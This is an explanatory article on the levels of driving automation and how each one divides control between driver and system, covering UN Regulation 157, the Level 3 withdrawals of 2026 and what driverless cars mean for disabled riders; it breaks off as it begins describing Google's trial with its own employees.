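# Conditional and full driving automation: how dividing control between driver and system affects human agency

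## What driving consists of and what each level of automation takes over

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do part or all of the driving of a road vehicle on a sustained basis. Some systems only control a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front. Others also steer, and a few complete whole trips with nobody behind the wheel. Engineers sort them into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by what the system does and what a person still has to do. Under conditional automation (Level 3), the system drives in certain conditions, and a person must take over when it signals. Under full automation, in the loose sense that covers Levels 4 and 5, the system drives and also handles its own failures. In a different approach, called shared control, the driver and the system work on the same task at the same time.

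How much agency people keep depends on which parts of driving they hand over to the system. A person can choose where the car goes without touching the wheel, or steer along a route that software picked.

### Michon's three levels of driving

The usual division of driving into strategic, tactical and operational levels comes from the Dutch psychologist John Michon, who proposed it in 1985. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the six levels of automation, builds on his scheme. At the strategic level, the driver plans the trip, deciding whether, when and where to go, how to travel and which route to take. At the tactical level, the driver manoeuvres in traffic, deciding whether to overtake or change lanes, picking a suitable speed and checking the mirrors. At the operational level, the driver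 makes split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration to stay in lane or avoid a sudden obstacle, most of them without thinking.

Decisions at higher levels of driving last longer. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau's *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, a paper from a project at the carmaker Saab, gives durations for a related scheme with four levels, which match Michon's three only approximately but follow the same order. Holding speed and lane position happens in cycles of less than a second. Adjusting position and speed relative to other traffic takes between a second and a minute. Keeping track of the car's condition, the traffic and the signs goes on for ten minutes or for the whole journey. Setting the destination takes a few minutes, mostly before departure, but the result governs everything that follows.

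Goals pass down from level to level, while feedback and disturbances pass up. Hollnagel and colleagues point out that a new destination or a tighter arrival time changes the driver's plans and may lead to riskier manoeuvres. When an active safety system suddenly intervenes in the car's handling, the driver has to adjust the manoeuvre, and a large enough disturbance affects the monitoring of the whole situation.

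Michon wanted a model of driving that "enables control to switch from one level to the other". Hollnagel and colleagues object that this wording puts control on one level at a time, whereas a driver can hold the lane, overtake, and monitor the fuel and arrival time all at once. Salvucci (2006), in *Modeling Driver Behavior*, similarly describes driving as a changing set of basic tasks that the driver must interleave. The objection seems right, and automation depends on the levels running side by side, because this lets a system take over one level while the person carries on with the rest.

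### The dynamic driving task and its limits

SAE International groups the tactical and operational work under one name, the dynamic driving task. It has six parts:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures

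The definition of the dynamic driving task excludes strategic choices. SAE International leaves these to the user, even when navigation software helps with the route. A system can therefore perform the "entire" dynamic driving task while a person makes every decision about where the car goes. But the person in the car doesn't always make those decisions. In a ride-hailing or delivery fleet, software may also set the timing, the route and even the destination to suit whoever dispatches the vehicles.

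Every system below Level 5 works only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions it was designed for. One system might work only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather. A system can reach the edge of its domain when conditions change, even if it stays on the same road. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway system that needs visible lane markings. If the markings fade for a short stretch, the system can compensate by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. If they stay faded for longer, it alerts the person in the driver's seat.

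That alert is the takeover request, called a "request to intervene" in the standard. It means the user of a Level 3 system must promptly perform the fallback, which is the response needed when a failure stops the system from driving reliably or the car leaves the system's operational design domain. A person who performs the fallback can drive on if the car still works, or can bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. A system that performs the fallback brings the car to such a stop, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. Fallback is a separate ability from driving, and a Level 3 system can do all of the driving without being able to guarantee the fallback.

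The current definitions date from April 2021. SAE International lists no later revision, and the technically equivalent text from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is still in its first edition. A successor has been in preparation since August 2023, according to the German standards institute's project entry, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

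### The six levels

The table below shows how the driver and the system divide the work while the system is switched on. It adds a column for strategic choices, which the official scheme lacks.

| Level | Strategic: the trip | Tactical: manoeuvres | Operational: steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Person | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
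| 1, driver assistance | Person | Driver | System does either steering or speed, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | Person | Driver, though some systems start lane changes | System, with the driver correcting it | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | Person | System | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4, high automation | Person or fleet operator | System | System | System | System | Limited |
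| 5, full automation | Person or fleet operator | System | System | System | System | All that a typical driver could manage |

The biggest change is between Levels 2 and 3. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, explained it to SAE International's editors in 2021 using Super Cruise, a General Motors system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Super Cruise is Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so the person in the seat must keep watching and is still driving. Some suppliers advertise "Level 2+" products, but Wendling rejected the label, saying there are no levels in between.

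A Level 3 user, by contrast, does not have to watch the road but must stay receptive. SAE International compares this with a fire alarm, which people notice without watching it. Wendling added that a Level 3 car cannot reasonably hand over in the middle of an emergency, so the system has to manage every safety-critical and time-critical situation before it passes the task to the person.

The only role that passes from the person to the system between Levels 3 and 4 is the fallback. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves onto an empty shoulder, but they still need the person on a bridge without one. A Level 4 system has to reach a safe stop without help. Level 5 keeps the same roles as Level 4 but removes nearly all limits on the conditions in which the system can drive. A Level 5 car may still wait out a white-out snowstorm, since a human driver could not cope with one either.

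Robotaxis that serve only certain areas are therefore Level 4, even with no one in the driver's seat. Božović (2026) classifies Waymo's robotaxis this way in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. SAE International considers it incorrect to call such a vehicle "fully automated", so using "full automation" for both Levels 4 and 5 is a convenience that the standard does not endorse. The reason, which also matters for agency, is that only a Level 5 car would meet every need for a person who cannot drive that an ordinary car meets for a person who can. Level 4 systems are not always difficult to build. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, and a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather may be much harder to build.

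SAE International says the level numbers name different divisions of work and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), which combines a review of criticisms of the standard with a workshop of seven European experts, found that people still treat the levels as a ranking. Specialists can also disagree about where a feature belongs. Kim and colleagues class lane keeping assistance as Level 1, while the standard leaves it out of Levels 1 to 5 because it intervenes only for a moment.

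### One lorry, six levels

Suppose a driver doing 110 km/h on a motorway comes up behind a lorry doing 80, two kilometres before the driver's exit. Taking that exit is part of the strategic plan. (Tanida and Pöppel, who propose a similar model with more levels, would put it on its own level, as a milestone on the way to the goal.) Deciding whether to overtake is tactical. Moving the wheel and pedals is operational, whether or not the driver overtakes.

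Whether the driver should overtake the lorry depends on how far away the exit is. The car gains on the lorry at 30 km/h, or about 8.3 metres per second. If it has to gain 100 metres to get from a safe distance behind the lorry to a safe distance ahead, the pass takes 12 seconds and uses nearly 370 metres of road. Two kilometres before the exit, the pass is easy and saves at most 25 seconds compared with staying behind the lorry. At 500 metres, it would leave about 130 metres for moving back in and taking the exit, so a sensible driver stays behind the lorry. If the driver changed destination and no longer needed the exit, this limit would not apply.

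At Level 0 the driver makes all of these decisions and carries them out. A car with automatic emergency braking can still be at Level 0, because the system intervenes only momentarily. So can a car with old-fashioned cruise control, which holds a set speed without responding to the lorry.

With adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 system, the car slows down behind the lorry and keeps its distance. The driver steers and decides whether to pull out. At Level 2 the system also steers, so the car can follow the lorry indefinitely without the driver touching the pedals. The driver still has to watch the road and react if something falls off the lorry, whether or not the system gives a warning. The driver normally decides when to overtake too, but Kim and colleagues describe newer Level 2 systems that work hands-off and can start a lane change without the driver requesting it. In such a car the system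 may begin to overtake, and the driver only permits or stops it.

At Level 3 the system monitors the lorry, checks the next lane and carries out the pass, though a person may still decide when to start it. One of SAE International's examples is a Level 3 feature that passes a slower vehicle when the driver or user activates it. A more general motorway system would decide when to pass, because planning manoeuvres is part of the task it performs. The only sure way for an impatient user to pass sooner is to take over the driving, and a Level 3 system must hand over control immediately. If the system works only on motorways, it issues a takeover request as the exit approaches and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user gets ready to drive down the slip road. If the user does not respond, the car may be able to take a last-resort measure, such as stopping in its lane with the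 hazard lights on.

A Level 4 motorway system handles the lorry in the same way. At the exit, it alerts the person in the driver's seat that it is time to drive again. This is not a takeover request in the standard's sense, because safety does not depend on the person's response. If the passenger sleeps through the alert, the car stops safely, some way short of the destination. The passenger also has less power to interrupt than at Level 3. Someone who asks for the wheel in a tight curve, or in a convoy with small gaps between the cars, may have to wait until the system determines that the change is safe. In a robotaxi whose service area includes both the motorway and the destination, passengers do not need to take the wheel, although a remote human assistant may send the car guidance when it gets stuck.

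In a Level 5 car, the person supplies a destination, which can be anywhere. The car passes the lorry or stays behind it, takes the exit and drives there. Some designs would let the person drive whenever they liked, while others would have no steering wheel.

The decision to overtake therefore moves from person to system around Levels 2 and 3, while the choice of exit can stay with the person even at Level 5. The standard assigns manoeuvres to whoever performs the dynamic driving task. It does not address whether a passenger should have any say over manoeuvres such as overtaking, for instance by asking for a calmer ride.

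### Shared control and traded control

Researchers distinguish two ways for a driver and an automated system to divide the work of driving. In shared control, both act on the same task at the same time, like two people lifting a table together. In traded control, they alternate, and each does the whole task for a while, like two people taking turns to drag the table.

At Levels 1 and 2, the driver and the system share control in this sense, since the system handles speed or steering while the driver watches, plans and corrects. In closer forms of sharing, both apply force to the same steering wheel and each senses the other's force.

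At Level 3, control alternates between the system and the user. While the system is on, it performs the entire dynamic driving task, and the user neither steers nor supervises. After the takeover, the user performs the entire task. SAE International defines the roles of driver, fallback-ready user and passenger so that they do not overlap, and a person moves from one to another during a trip. In the lorry example, the system and the user never work on the pass at the same time. This is also true during the handover, because the user is only getting ready to drive during the seconds when the system keeps driving after its request.

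Some ethicists nevertheless call Level 3 shared control. The term reasonably describes a whole journey, in which the person drives to and from the motorway and the system drives on it, but it is misleading about any particular moment. A driver who shares control with a system knows what is happening on the road and can correct a mistake as it develops, whereas a Level 3 user may have been reading for twenty minutes and must first work out the situation. Evidence that continuous sharing keeps drivers involved therefore doesn't apply to Level 3, nor do problems with Level 3 takeovers count against continuous sharing.

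The official levels leave little room for closer forms of shared control. Kim and colleagues report a general consensus that the standard handles human-machine collaboration poorly, and they cite a 2022 criticism by Steckhan and others that it implies an "all or nothing" view of human control. This criticism is strongest from Level 3 upwards, where the standard assigns all of the driving to one side. It is weaker for Levels 1 and 2, which require the driver and system to work together, although the standard specifies only which part each performs, not how they should interact.

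### Four meanings of agency

Arguments about automation and agency often go wrong because "agency" can mean at least four things, and a change to the car may increase one while reducing another.

Actual control is the power to determine what the car does, including the power to step in as well as to steer. A person can have it at one of Michon's levels and lack it at another. SAE International therefore discourages using the word "control" without qualification, because saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that the person has no authority left. Hollnagel and colleagues avoid this problem by attributing control to the driver and car together. They consider the pair in control if nothing unexpected happens, or if it can avoid unwanted results when something does. This is a reasonable test of safety, but a robotaxi with a sleeping passenger could pass it, so it does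 not measure how much control the person has.

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling an action and its effects. This experience can differ from the driver's actual role. A driver may feel in command of a lane change that the system largely carried out, or feel like a bystander at Level 2 while still having the whole duty of watching the road and the system. A system's name alone can affect how responsible drivers feel, which is closely related to their sense of agency. Research by Harms and others in 2021, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when the name contained "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist".

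Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to decide for themselves, about driving and about how to live. It need not depend on actual control. A blind passenger in a Level 5 car plays no part in overtaking a lorry, but may have far more say than before over where to work and whom to visit. A person who loves driving loses something they had chosen to do if the same car has no steering wheel. The common phrase "autonomous vehicle" causes confusion because it applies the word to machines rather than people. SAE International avoids the phrase, partly because autonomy in law means self-governance, whereas even the most advanced systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands.

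Responsibility concerns who has to answer for what the car does. The levels assign roles according to how the system is designed, even when people don't perform them. A Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the person who must take over, and a Level 1 driver who ignores the road is still the driver. SAE International describes these roles as technical, not legal, so a court may divide the duties differently. The user asleep behind the lorry has, for the moment, no control and no experience of control, but may still have to answer for the failure to take the wheel at the exit.

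## The case for conditional automation

Some ethicists favour conditional automation because they think it leaves drivers a say in how their cars behave. Engineers and carmakers like it because it can give drivers free time on the road long before any car can drive everywhere by itself. The ethical argument is weaker than it looks. The practical argument is sound in principle, but the first products did so little that BMW and Mercedes-Benz, the only makers offering Level 3 cars in Germany, dropped the option from their new models in 2026.

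### The self-determination argument

Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, set out the ethical argument in a short conference paper, and Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, restated it in terms of Michon's levels. Both works start from a 2020 report in which experts appointed by the European Commission asked designers to protect people's "capacity to decide about their movements". The argument has five steps:

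1. People have a right to settle personal matters for themselves. If a machine settles them, the decision really passes to designers, manufacturers or officials, who have no right to make it and no special competence.
2. Driving involves many such matters. The speed people choose and the room they leave a cyclist express how much they care about safety, other road users and the environment. These are tactical and operational choices.
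3. A system that takes over all these choices risks bypassing the driver's own judgement.
4. Under full automation, people could influence the driving only indirectly, for example by setting preferences in advance. It is uncertain whether that would be enough.
5. Respect for self-determination therefore favours automation that leaves room for the driver, "as happens in conditional automation".

A speed control that nobody could override in an emergency might be a problem even in a car with very little automation. Other examples are the distance a car keeps from pedestrians and cyclists, how it behaves at a crossing, and its route, since some people avoid certain roads to protect their privacy. A fully automated car might one day distribute the harm in an unavoidable crash according to values that its passengers never chose.

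Santoni de Sio and Fossa conclude only that self-determination "seems to encourage" conditional automation, and they don't regard every delegated task as a threat. They also think that another side of autonomy, the freedom to pursue a good life, points towards full automation.

Two of their own remarks weaken the argument further. They rely on the idea of meaningful human control, but acknowledge in a footnote that its proponents want some human to be in control, not necessarily the driver. They also say that if every driver made crash decisions separately, cyclists or elderly people might systematically be harmed more, so a parliament or government may be a better judge than individuals. The argument is strongest for choices that mainly affect the person making them, but many driving choices also affect other people.

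### What a Level 3 driver still decides

The last step has a bigger problem. An engaged Level 3 system performs the whole dynamic driving task, although Santoni de Sio and Fossa describe conditional automation as sharing control with the driver. The system controls the speed, the following distance and, if it can change lanes, the timing of lane changes. While it is on, the person in the driver's seat has no more control over these things than a passenger in a robotaxi.

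The international rules for such systems only let drivers take back control, not tell the car how to drive. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), operating the indicator triggers a takeover request rather than a lane change. Pressing the brake or accelerator beyond a certain threshold also triggers a takeover request.

The cyclist and the pedestrian crossing are poor examples for Level 3 too, because the regulation restricts these systems to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. In town, the owner of a Level 3 car drives as usual and can be as considerate as they like. The narrow operational design domain is what protects the driver's judgement here, and a Level 4 system that worked only on motorways would leave the driver the same choices in town. Choosing a route for privacy is a strategic decision, which a person can make at any level if the software allows it.

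A Level 3 driver still chooses when to drive. Someone who enjoys mountain roads and hates traffic jams can drive the mountain roads and hand over to the system in jams. This choice can also settle some tactical questions in advance. Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, works in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle, so a driver who switches it on behind a lorry doing 80 km/h is deciding not to overtake. Covering 50 kilometres then takes about 37 minutes, compared with about 27 if the driver overtook and held 110 km/h, but the driver can read on the way.

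This choice is worth having, but a Level 4 car with a steering wheel also offers it. Level 3 adds a stronger right to interrupt and a duty to take over when prompted. The self-determination argument is a good reason to keep steering wheels and override controls. If the aim is for drivers to judge individual manoeuvres, the argument supports Level 2 cars that require the driver's approval before changing lanes more than it supports Level 3.

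### When drivers choose to hand over

In *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation*, Ansar, Alsaleh and Farooq (2023) tested when drivers choose to hand over control. In a virtual-reality driving simulator, 68 participants completed runs of about five minutes and could decide whether to switch to automated driving. The researchers varied the weather, the time of day, the amount of traffic and whether the participant had something else to do, such as reading a virtual newspaper or playing a maze game on a virtual phone. Participants gave the system control in 129 of 172 runs (75%) and drove the whole way themselves in the rest.

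Having a secondary task made the clearest difference to whether participants handed over control. They did so in 82% of runs with a secondary task and 68% of runs without one. Darkness, rain and traffic each changed the figure by only a few percentage points.

Ansar and colleagues conclude that drivers hand over control when they want to do something else or when driving demands more concentration, as it does at night. Their counts support the first reason better than the second. At night, participants handed over in 40 of 43 runs with a secondary task and in 28 of 43 without one. Without a secondary task, they handed over slightly less often at night than by day (28 of 41), so darkness seems to have made them more willing to hand over only when they had something else to do. They handed over least often, in 12 of 22 runs, in rain and light traffic with no secondary task.

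Age and personality mattered less clearly. Participants in their thirties were somewhat less willing to hand over control than others. In the study's simpler models, the more participants attributed events to outside forces, the less likely they were to hand over control, although this varied a good deal from person to person. Some earlier researchers had supposed the opposite, that people who feel in charge of their own lives would be less inclined to use automated driving.

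The study is limited because about 70% of participants were students, less than 9% were over 40, and nobody could get hurt. People who come to a laboratory to try automated driving may also be more inclined than commuters to switch it on. Still, the results suggest that people value choosing when to drive mostly for the time it frees, which supports the engineers' reason for Level 3 more than the ethicists'.

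### Free time and a human fallback

Conditional automation is the lowest level that frees the driver's attention as well as the hands and feet. With Drive Pilot on, a driver in Germany may watch television, read a newspaper, work or relax (newmobility.news, *Germany allows Mercedes to drive autonomously up to 95 kph*, 2024). BMW's equivalent, Personal Pilot L3, let drivers edit emails or stream videos on the central display (BMW Group, *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*).

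Automation can reach private cars sooner with a human driver as the fallback. A private car has to go wherever its owner goes, including through confusing roadworks and down unmapped lanes. A robotaxi company can avoid such places by limiting its service area, but a private owner would not accept a car that could only drive on motorways. With conditional automation, the owner takes over in difficult places, so the system doesn't have to handle them.

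The rules rely less on the person as speeds rise. If the driver does not take over, a system that works only up to 60 km/h may stop in its own lane. A system that works at higher speeds, up to the limit of 130 km/h, must be able to change lanes on its own while coming to a stop, for example to reach a hard shoulder. A fast Level 3 car therefore needs much of the ability that defines Level 4. The person matters most after a severe failure, when the regulation allows the system to fall short of its requirements and requires only that it aim for a safe handover.

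### From button press to standstill

UN Regulation 157 sets out how a conditionally automated system must operate from when the driver switches it on until the driver takes back control. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and an amendment of January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Drive Pilot is an example of such a system in use.

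The driver must be in the driver's seat, belted and fit to take over, and must start the system deliberately. The road must have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, the weather must be suitable, the system must have passed its self-check, and a recorder must be logging whether the driver or the system is in control. For Drive Pilot, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland lists further conditions: the car must be in the right-hand lane with a vehicle ahead, and the outside temperature must be above 4 °C. If all the conditions are met, the driver can hand over the driving by pressing a button on the steering wheel once.

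Drive Pilot then steers, brakes and, if necessary, swerves within its lane. According to Mercedes-Benz, its equipment includes laser sensors (lidar), microphones that listen for emergency vehicles and a sensor in the wheel well that detects a wet road. The system also has to watch the driver. It must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, each within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it starts a warning and must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds. A driver who nods off could therefore sleep for about 45 seconds before the request.

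Some takeover requests are predictable. For a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. Others result from unexpected events such as missing lane markings, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry, and the system must issue them as soon as it detects the problem. The request consists of a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and any film or email on the car's own screens disappears. The system keeps driving, and within four seconds the warning must become more urgent and include a vibration or jolt.

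Drivers can respond by taking hold of the wheel and looking at the road, or by steering, braking or accelerating with their hands on the wheel. They then take over the whole driving task. The car must not switch to a Level 2 mode without notice, although it may reduce its steering support gradually.

If the driver does nothing, the stopping manoeuvre can begin no sooner than ten seconds after the request, except after a severe failure, when it can begin immediately. At 95 km/h the car covers about 260 metres in those ten seconds, and braking at the usual maximum of 4 m/s² takes nearly 90 more. Mercedes-Benz says Drive Pilot prompts the driver with increasing urgency, then brings the car to a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. The system then switches off, and the driver must restart the car to use it again. Determining whether ten seconds is enough for someone absorbed in a film requires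 experiments with real drivers.

Even at Level 3, the driver cannot always override the system. The regulation's introduction states that the driver can do so at any time, but its detailed rules allow the system to delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre, and to weaken or ignore a driver's input that would itself cause an imminent collision. This is a sensible precaution against someone who looks up from a newspaper and grabs the wheel in fright.

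### The withdrawals of 2026

The products that reached customers worked only in narrow conditions. The table lists the two Level 3 systems alongside the Level 2 system that BMW now sells in its iX3.

| System | Who watches the road | Top speed | Where and when | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive Pilot in Germany, Level 3 | System | 60 km/h, raised to 95 km/h at the end of 2024 | Motorways, in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle | About €6,000 to €7,000 |
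| Drive Pilot in the US, Level 3 | System | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Some highways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather | $2,500 a year, plus the hardware |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3, Level 3 | System | 60 km/h | German motorways, by day or night | €6,000 |
| BMW Motorway Assistant, Level 2 | Driver | 130 km/h | Motorways, with approval for use in 60 countries | €1,450, including some city functions |

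In January 2026 Mercedes paused Drive Pilot and left it out of the revised S-Class. Company spokesperson Tobias Mueller said Mercedes did not want to sell a system that "doesn't have much benefits" for customers, and he expected a more useful one within two or three years (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*).

BMW followed in the spring, dropping Level 3 from the revised 7 Series. It cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. In March its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if a viable business model emerged. Stellantis had already shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025. Market analysts at S&P Global, who report both decisions, attributed Stellantis's to high cost, complex validation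 and limited consumer interest.

Both German companies turned to supervised Level 2 systems. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, BMW's system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they keep watching the road, and it changes lanes after the driver confirms with a glance. In November 2026 Mercedes announced a similar system that can start lane changes by itself. Ashby (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* that it will reach Germany at the end of the year and the US during 2027. A companion system, due in the first half of 2027, will follow a whole navigation route through city traffic, including junctions and traffic lights.

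With this change, drivers trade one kind of agency for another. The new systems work on far more of the journey and cost much less. BMW's system also gives the driver a say in each lane change, which is closer to what Santoni de Sio and Fossa wanted than Level 3 was. But drivers lose the free time Level 3 gave them, because they have to watch the road throughout.

The withdrawals show that too few buyers would pay €6,000 for a system that mostly worked in traffic jams, not that people have no use for Level 3. Neither car let its driver read at 120 km/h on a clear road, so drivers gained free time mainly when traffic was bad. S&P Global adds that the systems often switched themselves off, which disappointed customers. Nobody has yet tested demand for a Level 3 system that works at normal motorway speeds in most weather.

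### Breadth against responsibility

Manufacturers limited their Level 3 systems to narrow conditions because they had to answer for the systems' failures. According to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, while the driver remains responsible at Level 2, although the law is more complicated than this and differs between countries. Every condition a manufacturer adds to the operational design domain, such as rain, darkness or higher speed, brings new situations that the system must handle without a supervisor. The manufacturer has to test for all of them and accept the blame if the tests missed something.

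A narrow domain limits that exposure but also makes the product less useful. Few people buy it, so the costs of lidar, powerful computers and testing are spread over a small number of expensive cars. Widening the domain could attract more buyers, but the maker would have to take on more risk before knowing whether sales would increase.

Level 2 avoids the problem by making the driver supervise the system. UN Regulation 171 treats Level 2 systems as assistance for a driver who remains responsible, according to the text published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Because the driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, a manufacturer can offer Level 2 on many more roads than Level 3. This wider use is not evidence that a Level 2 system drives better than a Level 3 system. BMW's Level 2 system operates at more than twice the speed its Level 3 system did, but only while the driver is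 watching.

National law further restricts the use of Level 3 systems. UN Regulation 157 has 57 parties, but each country must also change its own traffic law before drivers can use the systems. S&P Global names Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that have done so.

### Makers still pursuing Level 3

Carmakers are still developing Level 3 systems. General Motors plans one for 2028, and Volkswagen is among several companies working on them for China. Mercedes is developing a successor to Drive Pilot for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), according to WardsAuto, and is testing a driverless S-Class as a robotaxi in Abu Dhabi. S&P Global expects supervised Level 2 to grow much faster than Level 3 until 2030, but thinks cheaper sensors and better AI tools should make the next Level 3 systems more viable than the first.

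Regulators are also starting to allow broader systems. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted Regulation 185, the first international regulation for driverless systems. Regulation 157 specifies manoeuvres down to the seconds and braking rates. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the new regulation instead requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system and present a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

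China's first mandatory national safety standard for automated driving covers Levels 3 and 4, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

Common rules should save manufacturers some of the cost of meeting each country's requirements separately. The trade-off remains, because a company that wants its system to work in rain, at night and at 130 km/h still has to prove that it can and take responsibility for its driving while the driver reads.

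## The case for full automation

Supporters of full automation argue that people can gain autonomy by giving up control of the car. A passenger who makes no tactical or operational decisions can still choose the destination, and people who cannot drive can make that choice freely only if nobody on board has to drive. Supporters also argue that cars are safer without a human fallback. Crash records now strongly support this for ordinary city streets, but not yet for motorways. Full automation also improves access, but mostly for people who can get into an ordinary car unaided and pay the fare.

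### The good-life argument

Santoni de Sio and Fossa gave self-determination as a reason for conditional automation, but they weigh it against a second kind of autonomy, the freedom to pursue a good life. Mobility affects whether people can hold a job, see friends, reach a doctor or take part in politics. In Michon's scheme this freedom belongs to the strategic level, so a system can take over every manoeuvre without reducing that freedom.

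Advocates of full automation expect it to let people who cannot drive because of disability or old age travel independently, instead of relying on limited and expensive assistance. They also expect that everyone else could use their travel time for other things, with less stress and fatigue, and could choose where to live with less concern for how far it is from work.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that both gains, access and free travel time, require full automation. They are clearly right about access, because a Level 3 car needs someone who can take over the driving, and a blind person cannot. Their claim is too strong for travel time, since a Level 3 driver may already read or watch a film. But that driver has to stay ready to take over, and has free time only while the system is working. On a 50-minute commute with 20 minutes of motorway, a Level 3 motorway system frees 20 minutes at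 most. A car that drives the whole route frees all 50, and the passenger can sleep.

For people who cannot drive, the operational design domain also has to cover the whole trip. A car that drove itself only on motorways would not let them travel alone. Robotaxis come closest to meeting this need, even if remote staff sometimes guide the car.

### Riders who cannot drive

Some blind riders describe driverless cars in these terms. The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026), a New York Times report, follows Ruben Brunt, who has a rare eye disorder and sometimes travels an hour to San Francisco just to ride in a Waymo. He described "that feeling of independence and actually having the control". Brunt rides alone and chooses the trip, the music and the temperature, though he has no control over the driving.

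A driverless car also has no driver who could refuse a passenger with a guide dog. Claire Stanley, who is legally blind and has a guide dog, has had to "battle" for Uber and Lyft drivers to pick her up. The US Justice Department has sued Uber over discrimination against disabled riders. Stanley works for the American Council of the Blind, one of several organisations that advise Waymo, and Waymo has given money to some of them. Her experience is real, but these ties are a reason to look for broader evidence.

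*Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 1,735 US adults for the American Foundation for the Blind. Among blind and low-vision participants, 83% did not drive, and 47% considered it extremely important that companies develop driverless cars, compared with 12% of sighted participants. But of the 35 blind and low-vision participants who had ridden in a driverless car, 49% found the ride fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. Blind and low-vision riders had trouble finding the car, missed audible cues and worried about where it let them out. One said they had been dropped "nowhere near my actual destination" more times than they could count.

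The sample of riders is small, and 41% of all riders surveyed named a self-driving Tesla, which may include cars with a supervising driver. The problems also vary between companies. Waymo's app can make the car play a melody so that a blind passenger can find it. Double Tap's *Blind User Reports Accessibility Gaps in Zoox Robotaxi* reports that the controls in a Zoox robotaxi did not respond to a blind rider's screen reader, so he had to ask a sighted person to work them.

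Wheelchair users have gained far less. Heydarian and colleagues surveyed 159 people with physical disabilities and found that 68 did not drive, but only nine of the 159 had ridden in a driverless car. Current driverless cars generally lack ramps and any way for passengers to secure a wheelchair by themselves. Streetsblog (2026) reports that no existing car both meets Waymo's specifications and takes wheelchairs, and the vehicle Zoox designed from scratch can't take them either. Removing the driver makes travel harder for wheelchair users, because a driver can fold a wheelchair or help someone to the door.

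In August 2026 Kelsey Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, petitioned Nevada to halt Waymo's launch there. The state had just allowed Waymo to run up to 1,000 cars, according to Nevada Current. State law requires driverless taxi companies to provide accessible vehicles on request. Most do so by hiring human-driven taxis, but Waymo had no such contract in Nevada, although it said it would comply. Federal law offers less help. The Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* explains that the Act does not require any company to buy accessible cars. In a letter published by the City of San Diego (2026), advisers asked for at least 10% of each fleet to be wheelchair-accessible, with equal waiting times.

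Evidence on older and younger riders is thinner. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 57% of people aged 66 and over thought developing driverless cars was at least somewhat important, compared with 40% of those aged 18 to 25. The survey question measured attitudes, not use. Earlier research that Heydarian and colleagues cite found that older people wanted to be able to override the system, which a robotaxi passenger usually cannot do. In 2025, Waymo began offering 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix accounts linked to a parent's. The San Diego advisers asked companies not to exclude riders because of age.

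Price limits the benefit for all riders. Waymo rides cost about 30% more than other ride-hailing on average, according to The Star, and only 36% of the riders in the survey could afford to take a driverless car whenever they wanted. Among disabled riders, 22% could not afford another trip. Almost all participants (98%) considered good public transport important, twice the share who said the same about driverless cars. If robotaxis draw passengers and fares away from buses and trains, some disabled people could have less freedom to travel.

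### Google's trial with its own employees

The safety argument for full automation starts from the premise that people are a poor backup for an automated system. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, originally planned to reach the market quickly with a motorway system that kept a human driver on standby. It dropped the plan after a trial with its own staff.

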